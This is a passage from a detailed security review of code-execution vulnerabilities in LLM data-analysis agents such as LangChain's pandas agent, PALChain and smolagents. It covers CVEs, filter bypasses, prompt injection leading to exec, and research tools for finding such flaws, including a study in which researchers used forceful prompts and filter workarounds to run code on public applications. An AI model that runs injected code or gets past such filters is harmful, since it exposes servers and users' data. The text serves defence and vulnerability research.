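NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, from July 2025, describes an escape in version 1.14.0 that still got past the restrictions by using permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability in version 1.17.0, and OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives the vulnerability a score of 7.6.

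NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, from March 2026, states that the fix for a different vulnerability, CVE-2025-9959, was incomplete in a development version of 1.25.0. It lists three executor functions that, judging by their names, handle function calls, `with` blocks and assignments such as `x += 1`. An interpreter needs separate code for each kind of statement it supports, so a safeguard in one place can be missing in another. The record gives the vulnerability a score of 5.3 (medium) and states that the vendor did not respond to the report.

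#### What Hugging Face advises now

Hugging Face has described the executor more cautiously over time. An early version of *Secure code execution* called the interpreter "designed for security" and suggested a remote service for people who wanted to be extra cautious. The page for version 1.13.0 said that generated code is secure to run only when isolated from the local environment. *Python code executors*, a reference page for a later version, states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers with untrusted code to a remote executor.

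Pandas is not on the default list of permitted imports that Hugging Face shows, so a developer who wants to use it for data analysis has to add it through `additional_authorized_imports`. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, advises against adding to the list at all, because doing so can lead to serious vulnerabilities. It recommends limiting generated code to logic, maths, text handling and tool calls, and writing a specific, constrained tool for anything that involves a database or the internet.

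Hugging Face gives the example of Pillow, a harmless-looking image-processing library. If the developer permits it, generated code can save thousands of pictures and fill the disk. The executor counts loop iterations, but Pillow itself runs as ordinary Python and can write files. Pandas also runs as ordinary Python and can both read and write files.

### A smaller language

All these filters were meant to remove the dangerous parts of Python. The alternative is to start with nothing and add only operations that somebody has reviewed, so that any feature the developers forget is unavailable to an attacker.

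This works well for a few fixed tasks. Suppose an agent accepts only a column name, a comparison and a number, and the application does the counting itself. The agent can still find how many Titanic passengers had more than three siblings aboard, and a hostile instruction can at worst produce a wrong count. Vanna's newer charting tool, which takes a chart type and column names, follows the same principle. However, developers have to anticipate the questions, which they didn't have to do when the agent could run Python.

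Numexpr's language was also small, but its limits depended on the checks run before `eval`. A small language is safer if its interpreter implements only that language.

#### STELP

In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One tested a compromise, a configurable subset of Python that can still express general programs. Their system is based on transpilers, which translate code from one language into another. STELP translates Python into a controlled version of the same program.

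STELP parses the generated code and compares its syntax tree with a list of permitted elements. It then goes through the tree and handles each statement with a function written for that type of node, which applies the rules on calls, loops and running time. STELP sends calls to external tools, such as databases, through a separate proxy service with a time limit and automatic retries. When STELP blocks a program, it uses another language model to generate an explanation, which it returns to the model that wrote the code for another attempt.

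To test safety, Shinde and colleagues took the 164 programming exercises in the public benchmark HumanEval and had a model insert one of twelve kinds of weakness into the solutions. After people checked the results, 470 unsafe programs remained. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 161 of the 164 originals. CodeShield, a Meta tool that looks for known patterns in code, blocked 68 per cent of the unsafe programs and allowed 93 per cent of the safe ones.

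STELP had an advantage in this comparison because Shinde and colleagues configured and tested it on the same set of programs. They found the fewest permissions that would let the safe programs run, then tuned the configuration slightly. Lists of permissions made for 164 known programs will reject most code that does not resemble them. Calls to functions or modules missing from the lists account for 333 of the 470 blocks. Another 30 programs stopped with errors such as division by zero or a wrong type, which ordinary Python also raises.

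The unsafe programs also came from a model that was asked to insert weaknesses, including endless loops and files left open. Nobody who knew STELP's rules tried to get around them. The filters in PALChain, Langroid and smolagents failed against people who had studied them, so the perfect score is weak evidence that STELP would stop a determined attacker. The explanations STELP sends back could also help an attacker. In the tests, they led to an acceptable program within two retries in 90 per cent of cases, and a model under an attacker's influence would receive the same hints about which rule it broke.

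##### Correctness and speed

To check that translation does not change a program's results, Shinde and colleagues ran 361 programs from a public collection, chosen because they fit the permitted subset. Every output matched that of normal Python. This shows that STELP runs its subset faithfully, but the paper does not report how many programs the selection excluded, so it is unclear how much everyday code falls outside the subset.

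STELP usually added very little running time. Across 262 programs, each run 30 times, the median increase was 0.19 milliseconds and the mean was 4.93 milliseconds. A few much slower programs raised the mean, with increases of up to 520 milliseconds. Loops add the most time because STELP applies its controls again on every iteration. The delay would rarely be noticeable in an agent that waits for a language model to write the code.

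##### What the subset excludes

STELP's tested configuration permits eight standard modules and 25 built-in functions, none of which opens a file. It disallows class definitions and `with` blocks, and it stops any program after 200 milliseconds or 100,000 loop iterations. Pandas is not among the modules. One of the eight is `random`, which Hugging Face cites as a package that looks harmless but can give access to harmful ones. STELP's check on each function call may prevent code from reaching those packages, but none of the published tests was designed to check this.

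If the application loaded the Titanic table itself and passed it in, this configuration could probably run `len(df)`, because `len` is on its list. Most other questions need data frame methods, some of which write files, so someone would have to go through the pandas methods and decide which to permit. Langroid had such a list, and the 2026 bypass began with methods on it.

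## Why libraries choose these defaults, and whether the result is a vulnerability

The maintainers of these libraries had practical reasons to prefer `exec`, and most of them made sense for the libraries' first users. Passing the model's code to `exec` takes one line and runs nearly everything a model writes, whereas reviewing pandas method by method would be slow.

### The appeal of code that runs at once

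Newcomers often judge a library by whether its first example works. The Titanic notebook needs two imports and two more lines to produce an answer. LangChain still values this and describes Deep Agents as "an opinionated agent that runs out of the box". If the library required a container, users would have to install and start Docker before asking their first question, and some hosted notebooks don't allow that. When LangChain released its own sandbox, it listed not needing Docker among the main features, which suggests that Docker had been putting people off.

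Sandboxes also take work after installation. With `exec`, generated code can use the table already in memory, but Pigment, a business-planning software company, had to copy the table into its sandbox first. Its *Sandbox for LLM generated code execution* (2026) describes a tool that downloaded the data into a data frame, a step that saved the data frame as a CSV file and copied it into the container, and extra lines at the start of the generated code to load it. Pigment kept the data frame in the agent's stored state, which limited it to a few thousand rows. That was enough for a proof of concept, but many company tables are larger.

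*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes other drawbacks of isolating code. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, used a separate container each time it ran code, which made it much less efficient. Some web applications protect their server by running the code in the visitor's browser with Pyodide. But Pyodide supports only some third-party libraries, and the first visit can be very slow because the browser may have to download a whole Python interpreter.

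Many of these tools also began as experiments for developers working on their own machines. In the 2023 post about its new package, LangChain wrote that the library "started off as highly experimental" and included code execution because such uses were at the edge of what was possible. The assumption of a trusted local user persists in newer tools. In *docs*, a draft threat model for Deep Agents, Kennedy (2026) notes that shell commands can read the user's secrets and calls this "by-design for developer tools", since the user's own shell has the same access.

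Unsafe defaults are also common outside data-analysis libraries. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, most software for running agents now comes with some kind of sandbox, but users often have to turn it on.

Convenience explains why the code runs in the application's process, but not why some libraries failed to tell users. A clear notice would not have slowed the first example or removed any functions. An agent can also work without extra setup or access to the developer's machine. Deep Agents, for example, does not enable its local shell by default, as a reviewer of Kennedy's draft pointed out.

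### How the code reached public web pages

A developer can move an agent from a notebook to a website without changing the agent, because the web page passes visitors' questions to the same function the notebook called.

To find public applications of this kind, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for six functions and classes from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, including `create_csv_agent` and `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, and found 453 repositories. They followed the links in these repositories and discarded sites that did not work or did not use the functions, which left 24 applications. They found another 27 by searching app markets for terms such as "data analysis" and "csv".

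The researchers ran their own code on 16 of the 51 applications. They had looked for applications that seemed likely to run generated code, so this result does not estimate the risk for language-model applications in general. It probably understates the risk for applications that do run generated code, since 13 of the others failed with errors and 10 could not execute code at all.

Only two of the 51 applications ran the code in the visitor's browser instead of on the server. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers either did not think about security or did not want to give up functions and speed. Both explanations are plausible, but tests of the applications' behavior cannot show why developers built them that way.

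### Warnings that developers did not see

LangChain warned people about the CSV agent in a note at the top of its Titanic notebook. The note explains that the agent calls the pandas agent, which calls a Python agent, which runs the model's code, and it ends with "Use cautiously." But an early docstring for the pandas agent had no such notice, so developers who looked up the function in their editor would not have seen one. The note says only that generated code might be "harmful", without explaining that a stranger's question could make it so, and a reader could easily take this as a warning about bugs.

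In 2023, a user complained to LangChain's maintainers that several projects on Hugging Face, a public site, were using the pandas and CSV agents despite the note's warning.

Settings passed through keyword arguments are also hard to find. `create_csv_agent` accepts `allow_dangerous_code` but does not list it as a parameter. The error message quoted in *GPT LangChain experimental agent* refers to a security notice "in the doc-string of this function", meaning the pandas function, which the developer had not called directly.

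Tutorials can stay online long after a library has changed. The online notebook for one DeepLearning.AI course still used LangChain 0.0.179 when a learner had version 0.1.16 on their own computer. The old notebook kept working, so learners who used it had no reason to look for newer warnings. Other teaching material did not mention the interpreter at all, such as the description of the CSV Agent in Langflow's template for non-technical users.

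Some guides recommend a safer option but make that advice easy to ignore. LangChain's docs "HIGHLY recommend" using SQL to query CSV data, because it is easier to restrict a database connection than to sandbox Python. But the setup command in the same guide installs pandas and `langchain-experimental`, so the riskier Python option is also ready to use.

Consumer Reports found CVE-2023-39659 hard to follow because problems in five LangChain components, including the maths chain and the pandas agent, all seemed connected to it. Liu and colleagues write that LangChain, LlamaIndex and Streamlit began warning users about the affected functions after the researchers had disclosed the flaws, by which time public applications already depended on those functions.

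### The maintainers' case

Maintainers argue that a Python tool is supposed to run Python, so running it cannot be a flaw. They also argue that they cannot know where developers will use their library. They therefore leave sandboxing to those developers, as Gruevski did with `PALChain`.

LangChain's *Security policy* gives developers the same responsibility. It recommends narrow permissions, read-only credentials and containers, and advises developers to assume that a model may use its access in any way the permissions allow. For example, if a database password permits deletion, they should assume the model may delete data.

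LangChain's rules for vulnerability reports follow from this view. LangChain currently accepts a report about prompt injection only if the injection exploits a flaw in the framework's own code. It also excludes non-default configurations, deprecated functions and archived repositories. A report about hostile questions to the pandas agent would probably fail on all of these grounds. Under an earlier bounty policy, LangChain excluded `langchain-experimental` from rewards and promised to mark reports about it as "interesting or waste of time".

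Kennedy's draft also treats prompt injection that leads to tool use as outside the project's responsibility. When a reviewer asked why, Kennedy replied that LangChain does not restrict which models developers use, so it cannot guarantee their accuracy or safety. Kennedy's second proposal, from April 2026, describes a shell tool that runs model-written commands without validation "by design" and leaves isolation to separate execution policies.

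LangChain has also disputed a CVE on these grounds. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious email makes an application run arbitrary code through LangChain's Gmail toolkit. LangChain replied that the code execution came from "user-written code" that did not follow its security practices. NVD still lists the record but labels it "Disputed".

If LangChain's account is correct, the maintainers have a stronger defense in the Gmail case than in the pandas agent case, because the user added the dangerous part. LangChain itself put the interpreter in the pandas agent and connected it to the model.

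### The reporters' case

The opposing argument is based on that connection. A developer who calls `create_csv_agent` wants answers about a file, but the library contains the entire path from a stranger's text to running code. On this view, the library is unsafe as shipped if nobody tells the developer about that path. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, a blog post, advises developers not to expose chains that run Python or SQL to user input "unless you really, really know what you're doing".

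Many maintainers have accepted such reports. Liu and colleagues found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 libraries, and the maintainers confirmed 17 of them. Maintainers of eight libraries replied within about two days, but fixes often took much longer. Confirming a report may mean only that the maintainer could reproduce the behaviour, but Langroid's maintainers also issued a patch and added warnings.

Bug-bounty decisions have been less consistent. The LangChain page on huntr, the platform that also handled one of the Vanna reports, lists these outcomes:

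| Report about LangChain | Date listed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection leading to arbitrary code execution | 1 February 2024 | Informative |
| Bypass of two earlier `PALChain` fixes | 16 May 2024 | Not applicable |
| Control of a server through a prompt | 24 September 2024 | Not applicable |
| Prompt injection in `GraphCypherQAChain`, which has a model write database queries | 26 September 2024 | CVE-2024-8309 and $125 |

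The last two reports are dated two days apart, and both describe a prompt that produces harmful instructions for another system. The page does not explain the decisions, but LangChain's exclusions for tools and experimental code may account for some of them. If so, the outcome depended partly on which package contained the flaw.

### A private notebook and a public chatbot

The maintainers' position works well for an analyst who uses a pandas agent in a private notebook to study a table the analyst made. Requiring a container would add daily inconvenience for little benefit. Anthropic's guide to deploying agents similarly distinguishes a developer on a laptop from a company that processes customer data in a shared system.

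The position is weaker if the table came from someone else, because a cell could contain an indirect prompt injection. The analyst has accepted the risk of their own questions but may not have considered the risk from the data, so a notice is useful even in a notebook.

Now suppose the same agent answers visitors' questions on a public website. The maintainers' division of labour protects anyone only if the developer knows about the interpreter, understands that visitors can control it, and builds a sandbox. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that developers often missed at least one of these steps. Visitors whose files are on the server cannot make up for this, because they do not know which library the site uses.

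The reporters' position fits the chatbot better, but the library does not bear all the responsibility. A developer who reads LangChain's error message, sets the flag to `True` and publishes the site without a sandbox has made an informed choice. Developers using Langflow before version 1.8.0 did not have that choice, so most of the responsibility lay with Langflow.

Severity scores depend on which of these two situations the scorer assumes. In the discussion of the Deep Agents draft, Kennedy wrote that CVSS scores for a library should be based on the "worst-case usage". For a pandas agent, the worst case is the public chatbot. By this standard, the score of 7.8 for LangChain's missing opt-in is too low, because it is based on a local attack.

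### Guidance for suppliers and developers

In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published secure-by-design guidance that puts more of the burden on suppliers. It recommends that they make products safe to use without extra configuration and replace hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of turning a protection off. Vanna instead kept generated charts on and published a hardening guide. However, the guidance is voluntary and is mainly for software manufacturers, not volunteers who maintain open-source projects.

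The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, looks at the finished application. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes "improper output handling", which covers passing a model's output to functions such as `exec` without adequate checks. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers agents with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task requires. An agent that counts rows by running code in an interpreter with access to the whole server fits both descriptions. OWASP's separate list for agents, from December 2025, includes unexpected code execution.

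These lists are useful to developers who know what their application contains, but less so to someone who has installed a CSV agent without realising that it passes model output to `exec`.

### When a default counts as a vulnerability

Security databases recorded insecure defaults as weaknesses long before these agents existed. The *CWE-1188* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, covers insecure defaults that the supplier expects an installer or administrator to change, and links 404 vulnerabilities to the category. It is harder to decide which defaults are insecure enough to qualify.

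In 2026 the CVE Program reconsidered whether insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities. zmanion's *Vulnerability determination for insecure default configurations* summarises the objections to a rule that they should, which are that "insecure" is subjective and that suppliers might make worse design choices to avoid getting a CVE. The discussions kept returning to an "element of surprise". A default that surprises users would count, while one that is well known, clearly documented and stable would tend not to.

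The CVE Program's new *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026 and use much the same test. CNAs, which assign CVE identifiers, should treat a default as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, or if attackers can exploit it directly. They may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. They should not treat a well-documented, non-default setting as a vulnerability if an authorised user chose it. If a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed.

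The rules do not apply to existing CVEs, but they can be used to compare the libraries. The results in this table are inferences from the rules, not decisions by the CVE Program.

| Case | Relevant facts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Vanna's `ask` | Runs generated code by default; reference does not explain `visualize` | Vulnerability |
| LangChain's pandas agent before the opt-in | Interpreter always present; warning in the notebook but not in an early docstring; LangChain later changed the default | Probably a vulnerability |
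| LangChain's pandas agent with the flag set to `True` | Developer chose a documented, non-default setting | Not a vulnerability in LangChain |
| Langflow's CSV Agent before version 1.8.0 | Flag hard-coded to `True`; no way to turn it off | Vulnerability in Langflow |
| PandasAI version 3 without a sandbox | Runs code in the application's process by default; documentation recommends a sandbox for production | Open to dispute |

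Whether PandasAI's default is a vulnerability is hard to decide, because the documentation describes the risk but an attacker who controls the generated code can exploit the default directly. CrewAI made a similar defence of its fallback, which is also documented.

Under another rule, which affects in-process filters, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" protection should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the protection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. LangChain could cite this rule if someone found another way around `PALChain`'s validator. The person reporting the bypass could answer that a filter inside the Python process is fundamentally ineffective against sophisticated attackers, which is close to what LangChain's own warning implies.

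## Finding code-execution paths, and how many have been found

A vulnerability gets a CVE identifier only after somebody finds a path from a request to code execution. Reading the source by hand is practical for a single function, but LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files by 2023. Liu and colleagues automated much of the search with LLMSmith, a tool they presented in 2024. They also used its list of functions to find public applications to attack.

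### Searching backwards from `exec`

LLMSmith starts from functions that run code or system commands, such as `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run`, and traces their callers:

1. It searches the library's text for files that mention the function by name.
2. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, for those files only.
3. It finds the function's callers in the graph and adds them to the chain.
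4. It repeats the search for each caller until it reaches a public function that accepts outside input, or runs out of callers.

In LangChain's pandas agent, the search finds `exec` in `PythonAstREPLTool._run`. An ordinary search would stop there, because `AgentExecutor` calls that method only indirectly, after the model has chosen a tool. In such cases, LLMSmith looks for the place where the library creates the tool, which here is inside `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`. Developers call that function directly, so the call chain is complete.

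Building the graph piece by piece made the search practical. PyCG, the call-graph program that LLMSmith uses for individual files, produced no result after more than 24 hours on the complete LangChain or LlamaIndex library. Across 11 frameworks, PyCG alone found 13 chains, while LLMSmith found 51 in under a minute.

LLMSmith also saves time by not tracking how data moves through the code. A chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that a visitor's input can reach `exec`. The researchers checked that by hand, which is feasible for 51 chains.

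### From 51 chains to 20 vulnerabilities

The 51 chains led back to 18 public functions, in which Liu and colleagues confirmed 20 vulnerabilities. LLMSmith extracted one chain (2.0 per cent) incorrectly, and seven (13.7 per cent) could not be used to run arbitrary code. In some of those seven, LLMSmith had traced the calls correctly, but an outsider could not control what reached `exec`, or the framework protected the code that ran.

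Auto-GPT had two chains but was counted as having no vulnerabilities because it ran the code in a Docker container. However, other researchers had already found a container escape that involved overwriting a configuration file (CVE-2023-37273).

The number of chains LLMSmith missed is harder to estimate. The tool resolved six of the eight indirect calls that the researchers knew about, but that figure doesn't cover chains that both it and the researchers missed.

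Of the 20 vulnerabilities, 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of them with a prompt. The other three needed a malicious file or a direct request to the server, so they did not depend on how a model responded.

The prompts worked better on some libraries than on others. LangChain's agents would run code if someone asked. PandasAI put the user's question into a long template, and the model often ignored a short attack instruction inside it. The developers wrote the template to improve answers, so this protection was accidental, and Liu and colleagues overcame it with more forceful wording. They also had to get past PandasAI's in-process filter.

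#### Attacks on working applications

Liu and colleagues tested 51 public applications. They ran code on 16 and manipulated database queries on one more, for a total of 17. Because a model can invent plausible output for code that never ran, they first asked for results that a model could not guess, such as a checksum of a random string, and 20 applications passed this test.

Seven of the 16 applications ran the researchers' code without any special wording. Another seven needed a prompt that overcame the model's restrictions, and two needed code that got around a filter. The researchers could gain lasting control of the server in 14 cases, and full administrator rights in four.

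Attacks succeeded on one in three applications overall, but on 14 of the 24 from GitHub and only three of the 27 from app markets. Seven of the GitHub applications did not work properly, so attacks succeeded on 14 of the 17 that did. That figure is more relevant to a developer who knows that an application contains one of these functions, although the models behind the applications have changed since.

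### Why data-flow tools stop at the model

People had to check LLMSmith's chains because ordinary data-tracking tools do not work across a model call. Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep use taint analysis. They mark data from outside as tainted, follow it through the program and report when it reaches a dangerous function, called a sink. If they cannot read a function's code, they rely on a data-flow summary, which lists the inputs that can affect the function's output. For a function that joins two pieces of text, for example, the summary would list both.

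No such summary exists for a language model, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*. The application puts a visitor's question into a prompt, sends it to the model and gets text back. The model produces that text using its weights, so there is no program code for CodeQL or Semgrep to analyze. Neither tool marks the reply as tainted, so they cannot trace the question to `exec` and give no warning.

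A tool could instead treat every reply as tainted by everything in the prompt. This lets it track data from the prompt into the reply, but produces many false alarms. When Xu, Cheng and colleagues tried it on 353 possible flows from real programs, only 31.2 per cent of the alarms were correct.

For a simple data-analysis agent, the cautious assumption is right because the user's question is meant to determine the generated code. It is harder to trace the model's reply through the agent's indirect calls to the Python tool. The false alarms matter more in large applications, where one prompt may combine many values and the program may use the reply in several places.

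### Finding vulnerabilities by running the agent

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, avoids the problem of the missing summary by letting the model answer. Its tool, AgentFuzz, is based on fuzzing, which means running a program with many different inputs to see whether any causes a failure. Ordinary fuzzers change individual bytes, which would turn an English request into nonsense, so AgentFuzz changes the meaning of the request instead.

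AgentFuzz first extracts call chains that lead to dangerous functions. Developers usually name classes and methods after what they do, so AgentFuzz gives these names to a language model, which writes a request that should make the agent use the relevant tool. AgentFuzz then runs the agent and scores the request by how well its meaning fits the tool and how close the program came to the dangerous function. It rewrites the best requests and tries again.

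One agent in the study had a document-search tool that passed part of its input to `eval`, but only if the input contained a particular marker. To reach `eval`, a request had to include the marker and make the model choose this tool over two others. AgentFuzz uses one method to change what the request asks for, so that the model chooses the tool, and another to change the words that end up as the tool's input, so that they include the marker.

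AgentFuzz was tested on 20 widely used open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them. These included SQL injection as well as code execution, and 23 CVE identifiers had been assigned by the time of publication. All 34 were exploitable, so AgentFuzz's precision was 100 per cent, 33 times that of LLMSmith on the same agents. This implies that only about 3 per cent of LLMSmith's reports were correct.

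That figure does not contradict LLMSmith's own error rate of 2.0 per cent, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues looked for chains of calls in libraries and then checked by hand whether they were dangerous. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested complete web applications and counted a report as correct only if an attacker could exploit it. Many chains in the code are useless to an attacker who can only type a request.

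The groups also disagree about whether such flaws matter inside a container. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that they do, because the code may still reach the agent's model key or a connected database.

Each AgentFuzz report includes a request that triggers the flaw, which makes the report hard for a maintainer to dismiss. But fuzzing cannot show that an agent is safe, because a request that wasn't tried might still trigger a flaw.

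### Supplying the missing summary

Other researchers have kept taint analysis and tried to make it track data through the model call. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's reply as tainted, then uses a language model to discard false alarms. The researchers applied it to 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five.

#### Labelling what the model does

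PRISM, a method developed by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, produces a summary for each model call. It compares every value that the program inserted into the prompt with the reply. The model may have copied the value, paraphrased it, shortened it, reduced it to a yes or no, or ignored it. PRISM has 25 labels for such outcomes, and three language models assign them by majority vote. If all the labels for a value mean that it left no trace in the reply, PRISM drops that flow. Otherwise, another model checks whether the reply can reach a dangerous function.

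PRISM achieved an F1 score of up to 81.7 per cent on the 353 possible flows. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows that a method finds. Treating every reply as tainted scored 47.5 per cent, and asking a model to judge the whole path at once scored between 50.0 and 62.8 per cent.

The labels probably explain only part of the improvement. The label "Ignored" applied to 30 of the 353 flows, so the check of the surrounding code must have removed most of the false alarms. The labels also help set priorities, because when the model had written code from a value, that value could reach a dangerous function in 85.2 per cent of cases.

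Xu, Cheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, using the code from before and after each fix. PRISM classified all 12 versions correctly. The sample is small, partly because the researchers could reproduce only these six of OpenClaw's closed prompt-injection reports on the two models they tried. They attribute the failed reproductions to the models' safety training. The same application code can therefore be exploitable with one model but not another.

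#### Reading the model's attention

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examines the model's internal computation. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that determines how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that small changes to an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention. But a model can read an input without using it. Sightline therefore records how strongly each part of the model reads each input, and a classifier trained on labelled examples estimates whether the output used it.

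Any method that drops flows will sometimes drop a real one. Sightline lets the user choose an acceptable rate of such misses, α. To set the threshold, the researchers take one real flow from each of *n* groups of related repositories, score them all and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position *k*, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. Sightline drops only inputs that score below the threshold. If a new program resembles the ones in the sample, its real flow is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than α. With 1,000 groups and α at 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

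At this setting, Sightline missed about 1 per cent of real flows and removed between 43.9 and 65.6 per cent of the false ones, depending on the model, compared with between 22.4 and 37.7 per cent for the best competing method. Sightline's median time was at most 0.2 seconds per call, while labelling with a language model took about 13 seconds per input. If a company does not reveal its model's attention, Sightline can run the recorded text through an open model instead, with similar accuracy.

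Sightline needs a recorded call, so it is better suited to monitoring a running application than to checking code that has never run. Its guarantee is also an average over ordinary programs, and an attacker would look for the 1 per cent of flows that it misses.

The results in the table are not a ranking, because the methods had different tasks.

| Method | How it deals with the model call | What the researchers tested | Result |
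|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Traces function calls only; people check each chain | 11 frameworks | 51 chains, 20 vulnerabilities |
| AgentFuzz | Runs the agent and lets the model answer | 20 applications | 34 new vulnerabilities, no false alarms |
| TaintP2X | Treats the reply as tainted; a model discards false alarms | 75 repositories | 7 vulnerabilities confirmed by developers |
| PRISM | Labels how each input affects the reply | 353 possible flows | F1 score of up to 81.7% |
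| Sightline | Reads the model's attention | Calls from 2,103 groups of repositories | About 1% of real flows missed, 43.9–65.6% of false flows removed |

### How many vulnerabilities involve generated code

Vulnerabilities in AI software are common, but few can be exploited only through a language model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected records on 230 open-source components from three public databases and had 2,888 vulnerabilities after removing duplicates. Five security researchers read the reports, demonstrations and fixes to find out whether each attack had to go through a model.

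Only 41 vulnerabilities passed this test. In 20 of them, the application ran code or evaluated expressions that the model had written. Another seven involved generated database queries, and seven involved the model's choice of tools or tool inputs. In the remaining seven, the application displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely. The researchers published the 41 cases, together with 75 other vulnerabilities from AI software, as a dataset called LiLCVE.

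Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 51.2 per cent are rated critical. That share is higher than in the comparison groups, but Ma and colleagues give different figures for the gap in their abstract and their main text. The share is high partly because a flaw that lets an attacker run any code gets the highest CVSS impact ratings almost automatically, and nearly half of these flaws involve generated code or expressions.

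Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They studied 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects. In 11 of them, about 2 per cent, prompt injection led to code or command injection. Most of the others were familiar problems, such as missing permission checks or access to files outside a permitted folder. Both studies drew on huntr and public vulnerability databases, so their totals overlap and cannot be added.

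The total of 41 is also probably too low, because Ma and colleagues left out cases with insufficient evidence and considered only components on huntr's list. AgentFuzz led to 23 CVE identifiers from 20 applications, which suggests the number of known vulnerabilities depends heavily on how hard people look for them.

### Automated repair

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could fix the vulnerabilities in LiLCVE. They combined five repair programs with four models and gave each combination one attempt per vulnerability. A repair counted as successful if it blocked every test attack and the software still worked. The test attacks used fixed text in place of a live model's replies, so the results did not depend on whether a model complied with the attack.

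On average, the agents repaired 25.8 per cent of the vulnerabilities that need a model, compared with about 37 per cent of the other vulnerabilities in AI software. Generated code was among the easier categories, and about a third of attempts succeeded. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because a call to `exec` or `eval` is easy to locate. The repair program OpenHands fixed two of the 20 code-execution vulnerabilities with GPT-4o and 15 with GPT-5.2-Codex. Newer models are now available and probably do better.

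Other factors may explain some of the difference between the two groups. The odds of a successful repair were about 40 per cent lower for vulnerabilities that need a model when the researchers adjusted for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, but only about 22 per cent lower when they adjusted for all the factors together.

Most failed repairs either left an attack open or broke a legitimate function. One vulnerability in LlamaIndex allowed model-written SQL to create files on the server. Like the simple text filters for Python, the repair agent's fix banned certain words, so it also blocked harmless queries containing them. LlamaIndex's developers had instead configured the database itself to block the dangerous operation.

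A repair can pass this test and still be insecure. The researchers kept a test attack only if the developers' official fix blocked it, so an AI agent could pass by only matching that fix. Official fixes for flaws in running generated code have often been incomplete, as the repeated repairs to `PALChain` and the bypasses in LlamaIndex and Langroid show.

### Exposed servers

Wang and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, to look for 21 AI projects with remotely exploitable vulnerabilities. FOFA listed 353,211 matching services, and 63,243 of them responded. The researchers compared the version number of each responding service with vulnerability records. Of these services, 28,870 (45.6 per cent) had at least one known vulnerability.

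This figure is weak evidence about generated code because it includes any remotely exploitable flaw, and most flaws in the researchers' collection do not need a model. Three products account for 91.6 per cent of the vulnerable services: Ollama, which runs models; Open WebUI, which provides a chat page; and Dify, which builds AI applications. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) gives a larger count of 320,102 public services, but it too covers general problems such as unauthorised access and leaked system information.

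Version numbers also don't show how people use a product. Wang and colleagues found 987 responding Langflow servers in a scan before Langflow fixed its CSV Agent in version 1.8.0, so presumably almost all of them had the vulnerable component installed. But nobody has published a count of the servers with a public flow that uses it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can misidentify services and versions. It also covers only products with a recognisable web page or address, so a company's own "ask the data" page built on a library such as LangChain would not appear in the results as a LangChain application.

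### What CVE counts cannot show

CVE identifiers usually cover flaws in published products, so they leave out most applications built with those products. Liu and colleagues ran code on 16 public applications, but all 13 identifiers credited to them are for frameworks. Flaws in internal company tools are even less likely to receive identifiers, because outsiders cannot test the tools and their owners have little reason to disclose flaws.

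The number of CVE identifiers also differs from the number of flaws. CVE-2023-39659 covers LangChain's CSV, pandas and Spark agents, which Liu and colleagues count as three vulnerabilities. Several other flaws in their list had no identifier when they published. Conversely, `PALChain` received several identifiers for essentially one problem.

Comparing libraries by their CVE counts can therefore be misleading. A library may have many CVEs because researchers study it closely or its maintainers readily accept reports. LangChain's current policy excludes most reports about its old data agents, so a lack of new CVEs would not mean those agents had become safer. A small library may have none because nobody has searched it for vulnerabilities. Pandas-llm had only 18 GitHub stars when LLMSmith found two ways to run code through it.

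## Running generated code in an isolated environment

A developer who runs generated code in an isolated environment does not have to find every path from a request to `exec`. An attacker may still get the model to write any Python they want, but the code runs where there is little to steal or damage. The protection depends on how well the environment is isolated and on what the developer puts inside it.

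### The boundaries

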